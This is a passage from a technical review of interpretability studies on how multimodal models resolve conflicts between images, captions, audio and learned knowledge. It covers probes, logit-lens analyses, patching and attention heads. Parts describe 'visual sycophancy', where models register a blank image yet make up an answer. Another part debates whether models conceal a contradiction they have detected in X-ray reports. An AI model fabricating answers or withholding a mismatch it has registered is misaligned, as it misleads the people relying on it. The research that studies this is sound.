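In Gemma 4 E4B, probe accuracy rises gradually and peaks in the middle-to-late layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probe accuracy comes close to its final level within the first few layers. The outcome in Qwen2.5-VL appeared to settle late under the logit lens. The early and late results are compatible because a probe can pick up information that a lens misses.

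A probe can succeed at an early layer even if the outcome isn't settled there. The questions cover animals, emotions, environments and music, and a model may follow images more often in some areas than in others. The probe could then predict the outcome fairly well by detecting the type of question. The models also answered under different conditions in the main evaluation, where Gemma 4 wrote out a chain of reasoning before its answer and Qwen2.5-Omni did not. Some of what determined Gemma's answer may therefore have happened after the token that the probes read.

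### Model size

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle conflicts better. *Bigger Is Not Better* (Grob, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six model families on images that contradict general knowledge, such as a dog with five legs. Larger models relied more on what they had learned and less on the image.

Grob and colleagues also found that the expectation from training is already present in the early layers, before the network starts to integrate image information in its middle layers. This reverses the order in late override. But they studied a memory conflict, where the model doesn't have to read the expected number of legs from the prompt, so the order could be different with a false caption.

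*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. It adapts classic psychological tests of how people deal with competing information. Its result doesn't necessarily contradict the one about larger models, because computation grows with longer reasoning as well as with model size.

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) report in *Mixed Signals* that when text and image conflict, bias correlates with model size. Depending on the task and model, the gap between the shares of answers following each source ranged from 56.8 percentage points in favour of the image to 85.1 points in favour of the text. Models tended to follow the text on simple questions and moved towards the image as questions became more complex.

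Relative uncertainty may be one reason why model size might have no uniform effect. LLaVA-1.5-13B was generally more confident about images than the 7B version, which on its own should make the larger model follow the image more often. But if a larger model also understands the text better, the two gains could cancel out.

### Differences between models and differences between tests

Models differ in how often they follow the text on the same items. LLaVA-1.6 followed it much more often than Qwen2.5-VL in CLEVR-CONFLICT, and the LLaVA series followed it more often than the Qwen-VL series in the experiment with coloured shapes. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with contradictory captions, told the model which of the two to report, and also found biases that varied between models.

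The difference between the two models depends heavily on the test. When given false descriptions in Conflict-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL was 23 points more accurate than LLaVA-1.6. In CLEVR-CONFLICT, the gap in how often they followed the image was more than 70 points. The two measures are not identical, because a wrong answer on Conflict-VQA may follow neither the image nor the description. Even so, LLaVA's figure of 9.2% can't be taken as its general rate of following images.

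Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate the influence of the model from that of the material. They used 2,765 conflicts from three datasets and four models, blurring the images and replacing words in the texts to varying degrees. Their formula predicts the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer when the model has both sources:

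$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The term $\pi_0$ is the log-odds when the model gets only the question. The evidence $e_T$ is the change from that value when the model also gets the text, and $e_V$ is the change when it gets the image instead. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how much the model uses each kind of evidence when both are present.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on items with at most one degraded source, then predicted the results for new items with both degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. For every model, it predicted the results better than a rule that always follows the source the model is more confident about. The models therefore appear to combine the two sources rather than choose one.

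| Model | Weight on text relative to image | Strength of text evidence relative to image evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.36 to 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.44 to 2.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.41 to 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.86 to 3.07 |

The ranges cover the three datasets. The text provides stronger evidence throughout, because its answer is written out while the model has to interpret the image. Qwen3.5-4B gives the image more weight on all three datasets, but it leans towards the image only on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. On RealworldQA, which contains everyday scenes, the text evidence is almost three times as strong as the image evidence, and the model leans towards the text. Changing the dataset can therefore reverse a model's preference even if the model still gives more weight to the same source.

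The weights seem to reflect real differences between models. When Barua and colleagues switched to blacking out parts of the images and making the texts less relevant, the old weights predicted the results almost as well as newly fitted ones. Models in the same family can still differ, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives somewhat more weight to the text and Qwen3.5-4B gives more to the image. Balance points also shift considerably from one dataset to another in the appendix to *When Modalities Conflict*.

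The order of the inputs also affects which source a model follows. In one condition of *Tri-PvP*, the image shows a written sentence and the audio is a spoken one. Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of cases when it came first in the prompt, but in only 17.4% when it came between the other two sources. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image most often when it came last. Researchers who test only one order could mistake this effect for a stable preference for one source.

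Differences in depth are less well established than differences in preference. The studies that report them use different conflicts and define the decisive layer differently, and several compare only two models. Vankadaru and DuTell applied one procedure to eleven models and found that image evidence reaches the answer position somewhat earlier in the LLaVA models than in Qwen2.5-VL. CLEVR-CONFLICT found the same order, but Vankadaru and DuTell tested memory conflicts, and image evidence reaching the answer position is not the same as the model choosing an answer.

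## The view that the mismatch is registered but never becomes an answer

In late override and its rival accounts, an image answer competes with a claimed answer, and one of them leads at each layer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a gap between representing a mismatch and acting on it, which can exist without this competition. Most of the evidence for this view comes from questions with false premises, which a model should reject rather than answer.

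### False premises in film clips

The question about the young man's polo shirt comes from IMAVB, a test set that Nguyen and colleagues built from 500 film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip has one question about something visible and one about something audible. Each question has a version with a true premise and a version with a false one, which differ in a single detail, such as "maroon" or "blue". Options A to D are ordinary answers, option E rejects a visual detail in the question, and option F rejects an audio detail. A language model wrote the questions from captions, and the researchers checked all 2,000 against the clips.

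The study tested eight open models that process video, sound and text. Seven of them answered 57 to 75% of the visual questions correctly when the premise was true, but rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises. These seven rejected at most 6.6% of the false audio premises, and four of them rejected none. The eighth, Qwen3-Omni, rejected 72.8% of the false visual premises, but it also rejected many true ones and answered only 40.6% of the visual questions with true premises correctly.

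A model that answers "red" to the polo-shirt question could be answering what the questioner meant to ask, since the woman's dress is red. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly whether the visual description in the question was accurate. Averaged over true and false descriptions, the seven models were right 50 to 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answering the intended question can't explain that result. The result also makes it less likely that these models had a clear internal signal of the mismatch, at least in a form they could use.

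Warning that the premise might be false helped some models. With the warning, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 40.8% of false visual premises, up from 16.0%, but its accuracy on true ones fell by 6 points. Nguyen and colleagues call the gap "prompt-resistant", which is too strong for this model.

### Separating the signal from the wording

To look for an internal signal, the researchers trained linear probes on the last prompt token to tell false premises from true ones. At the best layer, the visual probes were right 76.5 to 86.0% of the time in seven models. (Baichuan-Omni-1.5, at 99.3%, is a special case.)

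The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-Omni is less impressive than it seems, because the probe's data contained two true premises for every false one, and always answering "true" would score 66.7%. With equal numbers of true and false premises, and only visual questions for both, the same model's probe scored 79.4%, and the probes for the seven models scored between 78.8% and 83.4%.

A probe could reach such a score without any information from the film, because false premises may be worded differently from true ones. In all three visual examples that the paper prints, the false colour is blue, so a probe that labelled any premise containing the word "blue" as false would get all three right.

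Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect by training classifiers on the question text alone. One used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It classified 73.4% of the visual premises and 71.4% of the audio premises correctly. Another used sentence-BERT, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and scored 66.8% and 57.3%.

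They then tried to remove the text information from the hidden states before probing them, a step called *residualising*. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the sentence-BERT vector of a question from the model's hidden state $h$. The directions in $h$ that $W$ relies on form the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and the researchers subtracted everything that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{res}} = h - V_k V_k^{\top} h$$

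A new probe trained on $h_{\text{res}}$ still scored 76.7 to 80.7% on visual premises in the seven models, 3 to 7 points above TF-IDF. On audio premises it scored 65.0 to 69.5%, below TF-IDF in all seven. The evidence for a signal that depends on the clip is therefore modest for vision and weak for sound.

Even the visual margin may be partly due to wording. The subtraction removes only what sentence-BERT captures, and TF-IDF's higher score shows that the questions contain cues the sentence-BERT classifier missed. A large language model's hidden states also represent text in more detail than a word count does. Nguyen and colleagues name a fine-tuned text classifier as the missing control. Another control would be to run the same models on the questions without the clips and probe the same layers.

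Such confounds can explain even perfect probe accuracy in a text model. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at a layer 80% of the way through a language model, but that differences in task format explained all of that accuracy.

The result for Baichuan-Omni-1.5 may be another such case. Its probes are almost perfect at layer 2, and residualising doesn't lower their scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to raw output from the video and audio encoders, but the clip is identical in both conditions, so the encoders' output should be identical too. The probes are probably picking up some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

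Reading the image tokens avoids the problem of wording, because the question comes after them and can't affect them. *Encoded but Unused* takes this approach with ordinary questions about an object's colour, material or shape. At the tokens covering a traffic light, for example, a probe measures how high "red" ranks against other colours at every layer. The study estimates that evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

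Since the probe can be wrong, the study also gives lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These come from a comparison with versions of the images in which the object is harder to see:

$$\text{share of errors with evidence} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing in the degraded image} \mid \text{error})}$$

If the probe found nothing in 20% of the errors, and found nothing in 80% of the same errors once the object was blurred, the bound would be 75%. The bound holds only if the probe finds nothing in degraded images about as often as it would in images that truly lack the evidence.

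These prompts contained no false claim. The results make it plausible that a model encodes the maroon of the shirt, but to register a mismatch, the model must also compare that colour with the word "blue", and it can only do so at later positions.

### What the lens shows

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the answer position. At each layer, they computed the probability of the correct option's letter, which is E for a false visual premise. The table compares the highest probability at any layer with the share of questions each model got right.

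| Model | True premise: correct | True premise: lens peak | False premise: correct | False premise: lens peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0% | 0.704 | 6.8% | 0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 0.685 | 16.0% | 0.122 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8% | 0.732 | 9.0% | 0.207 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 0.635 | 16.2% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 0.255 | 72.8% | 0.833 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 0.005 | 6.6% | 0.001 |
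| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 0.035 | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 0.002 | 13.8% | 0.001 |

The researchers place the first five models in a *translation-bottleneck* regime, where the lens detects the correct answer at the middle layers but the answer then decays. They place the last three in an *unembedding-misaligned* regime, where a probe detects the signal but the lens does not.

If the first description were right, the model would form the answer "a visual detail is incorrect" and then lose it, which would be a form of late override. The published numbers don't establish this, because the drop in OLA from 0.704 to 0.120 is between two kinds of question, not between a middle layer and a later one. To show decay, the researchers would need to compare each peak with the last-layer value for the same questions, but they report only the peaks.

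The peaks on false premises are also low. If OLA divided its probability equally among the six letters, E would have 0.167, more than its peak of 0.120. The few questions that a model answers correctly could account for much of its peak. If E had a probability of 1 at the peak layer in the 6.8% of cases that OLA answered correctly, those cases would contribute 0.068 to the average, and E would average only about 0.06 in the failures. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the correct cases alone could produce the whole peak.

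The results for Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni are more compatible with a lost answer. Even if E had a probability of 1 in every correct case, it would still average about 0.13 in the failures. E could have a small probability in every failure or a high one in a minority of them. The average can't distinguish these possibilities, but it does limit how often that probability could be high. In OLA, E's probability could have exceeded 0.5 in at most about a quarter of the failures at any one layer.

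Data for individual questions would settle this. For each failure, the analysis would record whether E ever ranked above the answer the model gave, at which layer, and by how much, then check the same letter at the same layer in the version with the true premise. If E often led in the failures but not in their true versions, that would support the view that an answer forms and then decays. If E often led in both, that would point to a general preference for E in the middle layers. Nguyen and colleagues saved the hidden state of every question at every layer, so this analysis wouldn't require running the models again.

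In Zhang's study of object questions, almost all the answers that seemed to be lost were the word "yes", which shows why the comparison with true versions matters. The format also matters. On MMVP, a harder test built from pairs of similar images, LLaVA-1.5 ranked the right answer first at a middle layer in only 29.5% of its errors, far less often than on the yes-no questions.

The unembedding-misaligned regime has a different problem. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output. OmniVinci answers 75.4% of the true-premise questions correctly, so the correct letter should have a high probability there if the model writes the letter first. A peak of 0.005 across all layers suggests that the model starts its reply with another token, or that the calculation counted the wrong version of the letter. The near-zero values may therefore be weak evidence about how the middle layers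 store the mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the regimes describe what this lens shows and may not be stable properties of the models, and that a tuned lens might show more.

### How much of the signal reaches the output

One analysis uses the results for individual questions, though only at the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the six letters by their final logits and checked how often the correct rejection came second. In the seven models that rarely reject, the correct rejection came second for 23.0% of the visual and audio false premises combined, compared with 16.7% expected from a random ranking.

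A slightly stricter baseline accounts for these models putting the correct rejection first in about 6% of cases. If the other places were random, it would come second in about 19%. The best baseline is the same letter on the same question with a true premise, where it came second only 15.2% of the time. The false detail therefore has some effect on the final ranking, but a small one, because the correct rejection still came third or lower for about 71% of the false premises.

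The researchers then tested whether they could use the signal to change the answers. Their method, *probe-guided logit adjustment*, trains a small network on the hidden states of 500 questions to estimate the probability $P_{\text{mis}}$ that a premise is false. The higher this estimate, the more the method adds to the logits of both rejection options. For option E the new logit is

$$L'_E = L_E + \sigma\big(\gamma(P_{\text{mis}}^{\,p} - \alpha)\big)\,(s\Delta + \delta) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}$$

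Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the best ordinary answer and the best rejection, so the boost grows with the lead it must overcome. The term $\beta$ corrects for a model's preference for E over F and has the opposite sign in the formula for F. The researchers tuned the remaining constants on separate questions.

They scored the result by *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on true and false premises. It rose by 9.9 points on average when they allowed each model to lose at most 3 points of accuracy on true premises, and by 15.0 points without that limit. With the limit, correct rejections rose from about 11% to 29.0%.

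Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode a usable signal. But in every model except Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the small network was right only 70 to 72% of the time, about as often as the TF-IDF classifiers given only the questions. A text classifier connected to the same formula might have produced a similar gain. The experiment shows that connecting a moderately accurate detector to the output can improve rejection, but it does not show whether the detector relies on the film.

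### Wrong reports on X-rays

Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, find a similar gap but draw a different conclusion from it. They tested false context by pairing chest X-rays with reports that didn't match, such as a normal X-ray with a report of disease. Four models had to state whether the image supports the report, contradicts it or is inconclusive. None answered "contradicts" for a wrong report, although the two LLaVA models often gave no valid answer.

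Probes separated matching from mismatched pairs with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.65. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random mismatched pair a higher score than a random matching one, so guessing would score 0.5. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that only measures how similar an image and a text are, reached 0.595 in the comparison with InternVL2-8B.

The researchers then tried to elicit a hidden "contradicts" answer from InternVL2-8B. They took the average difference between its hidden states for mismatched and matching pairs and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote its answer. At the highest strength, "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" stayed at zero. When they removed the "inconclusive" option instead, the model chose "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports, none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports, and 1.3%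 of the X-rays with true reports.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models are uncertain about the mismatch and aren't hiding a contradiction they have found. Their results fit the claim about hiding better than the claim about uncertainty. Output entropy was no higher for mismatched pairs, and Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of the wrong reports, which doesn't look like uncertainty. The researchers also didn't check whether the models can tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one without a report. If the models can't, they may hardly register the mismatch.

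The logit adjustment could work on film clips even though steering failed here. Adding a direction to the residual stream works only if the later layers turn that direction into the word "contradicts". The logit adjustment skips this step because the researchers themselves connect the signal to the rejection options.

### Blank images and a withdrawn claim

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine vision-language models 1,000 questions each, once with the photograph and once with a black image in its place. The prompts contained no false statements or user opinions, and a black image is much easier to detect than a wrong report. They call it *visual sycophancy* when a model registers the blank image and its output depends on the image, but it still makes up an answer.

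A model counted as registering the blank image if the image made a sentence such as "The image is completely black" at least about 4.5 times as probable per token. Linear probes also distinguished black images from photographs with at least 99% accuracy in every model, and in eight of the nine models they did so from the first layer on.

Earlier versions of the paper, which first appeared in March 2026, reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of all cases and no refusals, because their test was faulty. It compared the probability of the model's own reply with that of a fixed refusal sentence, and counted the case as sycophancy if the reply was more probable. But a model's own reply is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the reply is itself a refusal. The test therefore labelled 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's cases as sycophancy, although that model made up an answer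 only 1.1% of the time.

In the revised version, Hong and Quan read the replies instead. Visual sycophancy fell to 28.1%, and refusals made up 47.8%. They withdrew the claim that visual sycophancy dominates. The remaining cases are spread very unevenly across models. Pixtral-12B made up an answer despite registering the blank image in 71.8% of its cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models did so in less than 4%.

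Hong and Quan also no longer claim, based on the probes, that the hidden states preserve the evidence needed for the right answer. A black image differs from a photograph in almost every respect, so a probe can separate the two without any information about what the photograph shows. They now claim only that the hidden states register that the image is missing, and they note that the probes don't test whether the model uses this signal.

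## What happens when the image contradicts memory and not a claim

In a memory conflict, the prompt contains no false claim, but the image contradicts what the model learned in training, as when a banana is blue instead of yellow. When the leading answer changes between layers, the memory answer usually leads first and the image answer overtakes it, which is the opposite of late override.

### Visual CounterFact

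Much of this work uses Visual CounterFact, an image set that *Pixels Versus Priors* introduced in May 2025. The researchers found ordinary pictures, on white backgrounds, of objects that have a typical colour, such as strawberries. They then changed the hue inside each object's outline and kept its texture and shading. To pick the new colour, they prompted LLaVA-Next for the object's likely colours and chose from the five least likely common colours. A second group of images reverses the sizes of two objects so that, for example, a fly is bigger than a strawberry. The set has 575 recoloured and 877 resized images.

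Each image comes with one question about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and one about that kind of object in general, such as "What color are most strawberries?" For a picture of a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red". LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro answered the first question correctly for 82 to 84% of the recoloured images. They answered the second correctly for only 38 to 47%, compared with 84 to 87% when the picture showed the usual colour. They often gave the colour in the picture instead.

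The researchers applied the logit lens to both questions. When the question was about most strawberries, the memory answer became more probable in LLaVA-Next's middle-to-late layers, but the image answer overtook it near the end. In this case, the late reversal causes an error because the model follows the image instead of its memory. When the question was about this strawberry, the image answer was ahead by the middle layers and rarely fell behind.

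The reversals are also much more common in LLaVA-Next than in the other two models. On the general colour question, the leading answer changed at least once in 58% of items for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

Even in LLaVA-Next, the lead often went back and forth between the two answers. Items with a change averaged 1.24 changes towards the image answer and 0.79 towards the memory answer. In Janus-Pro, changes towards memory were more common, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.50 towards the image. The paper's summary, that models rely on memory first and on the image later, therefore fits some of its results much better than others.

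### The crossover in ten models

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (April 2026) extended the analysis to ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It used 493 recoloured and 727 resized images, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the image.

The study also changed how the lens looks up each answer. A vocabulary can have separate entries for "blue", "Blue", "BLUE" and versions that begin with a space. If a model is about to write "Blue" and the researcher checks only "blue", the image answer will seem weaker than it is. The study therefore takes the highest logit among six forms of each answer:

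$$z_\ell(\text{blue}) = \max_{t \,\in\, T_{\text{blue}}} \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)_t$$

where $T_{\text{blue}}$ is the set of tokens for the six forms. The *crossover* is the first layer at which the image answer's logit exceeds the memory answer's and still does so at the next layer.

| Model | Crossover on colour (share of depth) | Image answer ahead at the last layer | Hidden-state difference, successes ÷ failures |
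|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 82% | 1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 42% | 91% | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 1.00 |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | 1.09 |
| InternVL2 | 66% | 58% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71% | 75% | 1.02 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 0.99 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 0.96 |

An early crossover doesn't make a model more likely to follow the image. LLaVA-OneVision crosses over at 60% of its depth and has the highest success rate of the smaller models, while InternVL2 crosses over at a similar depth and has the lowest. The larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL cross over earlier than the smaller ones, as the study says larger models do, but the larger LLaVA-v1.5 crosses over later.

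The depth also depends on the question. Qwen2-VL's crossover is at 71% for colour and 64% for size. The size results are less reliable, because agreement fell to between 48 and 54% when the researchers asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger. The models may have been responding partly to the keyword.

The last-layer figures differ from the models' accuracy. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the image answer ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at the last layer, where the top-ranked word is the one the model would output. These models would probably have begun their replies with another word, and the lens was comparing two colours that were both unlikely to come next. In a later experiment on 293 of the recoloured images, InternVL2's accuracy was 83.6%, compared with its last-layer figure of 58% in the table, and Qwen2-VL's was 88.4%, compared with 75%.

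### Whether failures begin with poor perception

A model might answer "yellow" because it never encoded the blue. To test this, the study ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, then measured the distance between the two hidden states at a layer before the crossover:

$$d_\ell = \lVert h_\ell^{\text{blue}} - h_\ell^{\text{yellow}} \rVert_2$$

If the failures came from poor perception, this distance should be smaller in the failures than in the successes. In most models it was about the same in both. In LLaVA-v1.5 it was 20% larger in the successes, but only 33 of that model's items were failures. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-v1.5, it was larger in the failures. Across the seven smaller models, the distance hardly predicted which items would succeed, with an AUC of 0.528 where guessing would give 0.5.

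The distance reflects any difference between the two hidden states, whether or not later layers can use it to name a colour. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more specific test in *Seeing or Knowing?*. They trained an image decoder on ordinary photographs, then used it to redraw pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs from the image tokens at a model's last layer. Human raters found the altered number in 93 to 98% of the redrawn pictures, although the three models answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly. The decoder had never been trained on such animals, so it must have got the number from the image tokens.

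*Arbitration Failure* links success to the gap between the two answers' logits at the last layer. Across the seven smaller models, the average gap and the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847. However, a success is defined as an item in which the image answer has the higher logit at the last layer, so a model with a larger average gap will almost automatically have more successes. The correlation is therefore less informative than it sounds, and it doesn't explain what produces the gap.

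### How to measure when the image evidence arrives

The crossover shows when one word overtakes another under the logit lens. Vankadaru and DuTell (November 2026) used a method other than the lens to find when evidence from the image reaches the answer position. Their main experiment gives the model images of implausible scenes from the WHOOPS collection, with a sentence to complete. They kept only the conflicts where the model preferred the memory answer when it had no image, which left about 400 for each of eleven models.

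Their basic quantity is the *margin*, the image answer's logit minus the memory answer's at the last layer. For the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, it is the logit of "eagle" minus that of "parrot". Turning the picture grey removes some of the evidence for the eagle and lowers the margin. The researchers then look for the layers and positions that carry this loss:

1. Run the model on the original picture and record the margin.
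2. Run it on the grey copy, and save the hidden states at every layer.
3. Run it on the original again, but in one band of layers replace the hidden states at the image tokens with those from the grey copy. The network has eight such bands.
4. Measure how much of the drop in the margin this replacement reproduces.
5. Repeat for every band, and then do the same at the answer position.

The share reproduced is

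$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{grey}} - M_{\text{original}}}$$

where $M$ is the margin. Suppose that greying the picture lowers the margin from 2 to 1. If replacing the image tokens' states in one band lowers it to 1.2, then $R$ is 0.8, and 80% of the effect still passes through the image tokens at that depth. The researchers used only conflicts in which greying changed the margin by at least 0.5, because dividing by a very small change would give unstable results.

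In the first band of layers, replacing the states at the image tokens reproduces the whole effect, while replacing the state at the answer position reproduces none of it. In the late bands, this pattern is largely reversed. The *crossing depth* is the point where both replacements reproduce the same share of the effect. A crossing must occur somewhere because the evidence starts at the image tokens and the model reads its answer from the last position, so only its location is informative. It ranges from 0.53 of the network's depth in Llama-3.2 to 0.74 in Fuyu.

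The transfer is gradual. When Vankadaru and DuTell replaced states one layer at a time in LLaVA-1.5, the answer position accounted for at most 1% of the effect up to layer 11 of 32, and 11% at layer 15. The two positions were about equal at layer 20, and by layer 27 the answer position accounted for 88%. If the image answer leads well before this transfer, its lead may come from something other than the image.

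*Arbitration Failure* replaced hidden states from the blue banana with states from the yellow one, at a layer chosen through its crossover analysis. Replacing the states at all positions changed 60 to 84% of answers from the image answer to the memory answer, but replacing only the state at the last position changed at most 1%. The study concludes that interventions on the last token don't work for vision-language models, but a simpler explanation is that the replacement was made at too early a layer. LLaVA-v1.5's average crossover is between layers 13 and 14, where the answer position carries only 3 or 4% of the effect in Vankadaru and DuTell's measurements.

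However, crossing depth shifted when Vankadaru and DuTell used a different picture of the same scene instead of a grey copy, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. The route also varies between models, with hardly any of the effect passing through the question tokens in Fuyu but more than half in Gemma-3.

### Predicting the answer from the middle layers

Once the evidence has arrived, the model's answer should be predictable before the last layer. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this with a *readout* that needs no training. They applied the unembedding to the answer position's hidden state at a middle layer and subtracted the memory answer's logit from the image answer's. The table shows how well this score separates conflicts where the model gave the image answer from those where it gave the memory answer, measured by AUROC (also called AUC).

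| Model | Crossing depth | Readout at 5/8 of depth | Readout at 3/4 of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Idefics2-8B | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
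| Emu3-Chat | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fuyu-8B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The readout works better in models where the evidence arrives early. At three quarters of the network's depth, it predicts InstructBLIP's answers well but Qwen2.5-VL's barely better than guessing. The late crossing doesn't fully explain Qwen's result, because Fuyu crosses slightly later and scores 0.72. Qwen2.5-VL may hold the evidence at that layer in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. The absence of an image answer when a lens is applied to Qwen's middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

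The readout also predicts the answer better in most models than two things a researcher can measure from outside. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted the formula

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image answer wins})}{P(\text{memory answer wins})} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

where $\tau$ measures how clear the image is after blurring or added noise, and $\pi$ is how strongly the model prefers the memory answer without an image. Both affect the outcome in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma-3, the effect of memory strength was uncertain. The formula's AUROC for individual conflicts is only 0.60 to 0.71, though, so most of the variation comes from something else.

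The object that contradicts expectations is important to whether the image answer prevails. Blurring only the eagle, for example, lowers the margin more than blurring everything else. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring that object alone raised the share of conflicts in which the image answer prevailed by 10 to 35 percentage points. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, kept the image answer in 83 to 91% of cases when shown a crop of the object, but in only 30 to 51% when shown a random crop of the same size.

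### The attention heads that carry each answer

Each layer's attention part has many *heads*, which gather information from other positions separately. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for heads that favour one answer in these conflicts. In one example, the image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the answer position in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma-3. Attention tended to favour the image answer, "sun", while the feed-forward parts tended to favour the answer from memory, "moon". The heads with the strongest preferences were mostly in the last layers.

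Ortu and colleagues then selected the 20 heads that most favoured each answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, reducing the image heads' attention to the picture and increasing the memory heads' attention to the text raised the share of memory answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%, so the heads influence the answer.

Vankadaru and DuTell selected 20 image heads in the same way for each of their models. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4 to 25% of the image answers in seven of the eight architectures. Recovering image answers that had lost to memory was harder. Tripling each head's deviation from its average recovered 12 to 33% of them in nine models. Since the models had given the memory answer in only 18 to 36% of conflicts, this changed the outcome in at most about 12 of every 100 conflicts. On a second set of images, amplifying the chosen heads worked better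 than amplifying random ones in only five of the nine models, and it lost more correct image answers than the researchers had set as acceptable.

Ortu and colleagues think these image heads matter only when image and memory conflict, because suppressing them left accuracy unchanged on ordinary yes-no questions about objects. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that removing the heads lowered the margin by a comparable amount whether image and memory agreed or conflicted. Both results can be true, because a lower margin changes the answer only if it falls below zero. The margin is therefore the more sensitive test, and it suggests that the heads are part of how the model normally uses images.

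In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind answers from memory. They asked five models about recoloured objects in two ways, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?", and kept the items that a model answered correctly both times. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of the heads strongly affected which answer the model gave. Removing the heads that promoted the switch to the memory answer changed 68 to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question.

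Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need these few heads to answer from memory. The heads may instead respond to the word "usually". In every item the researchers kept, the model gave the image answer when asked about the picture, so the main experiment doesn't show that the same heads are responsible when a model is asked about a blue banana in the picture and wrongly answers "yellow".

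Their order of events also seems to contradict the lens results. They moved the last token's hidden state from one question's run into the other's. Hidden states from the "here" question changed the answer 3 to 19 layers earlier than those from the "usually" question, which they take as a sign that visual information comes first. But the picture was the same in both runs, so the moved states differ mainly in what the question asks for. If the models already favor the image, a smaller change is also enough to push them towards the image answer. The lens can still rank the memory answer higher at those layers.

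### What carries over to false claims

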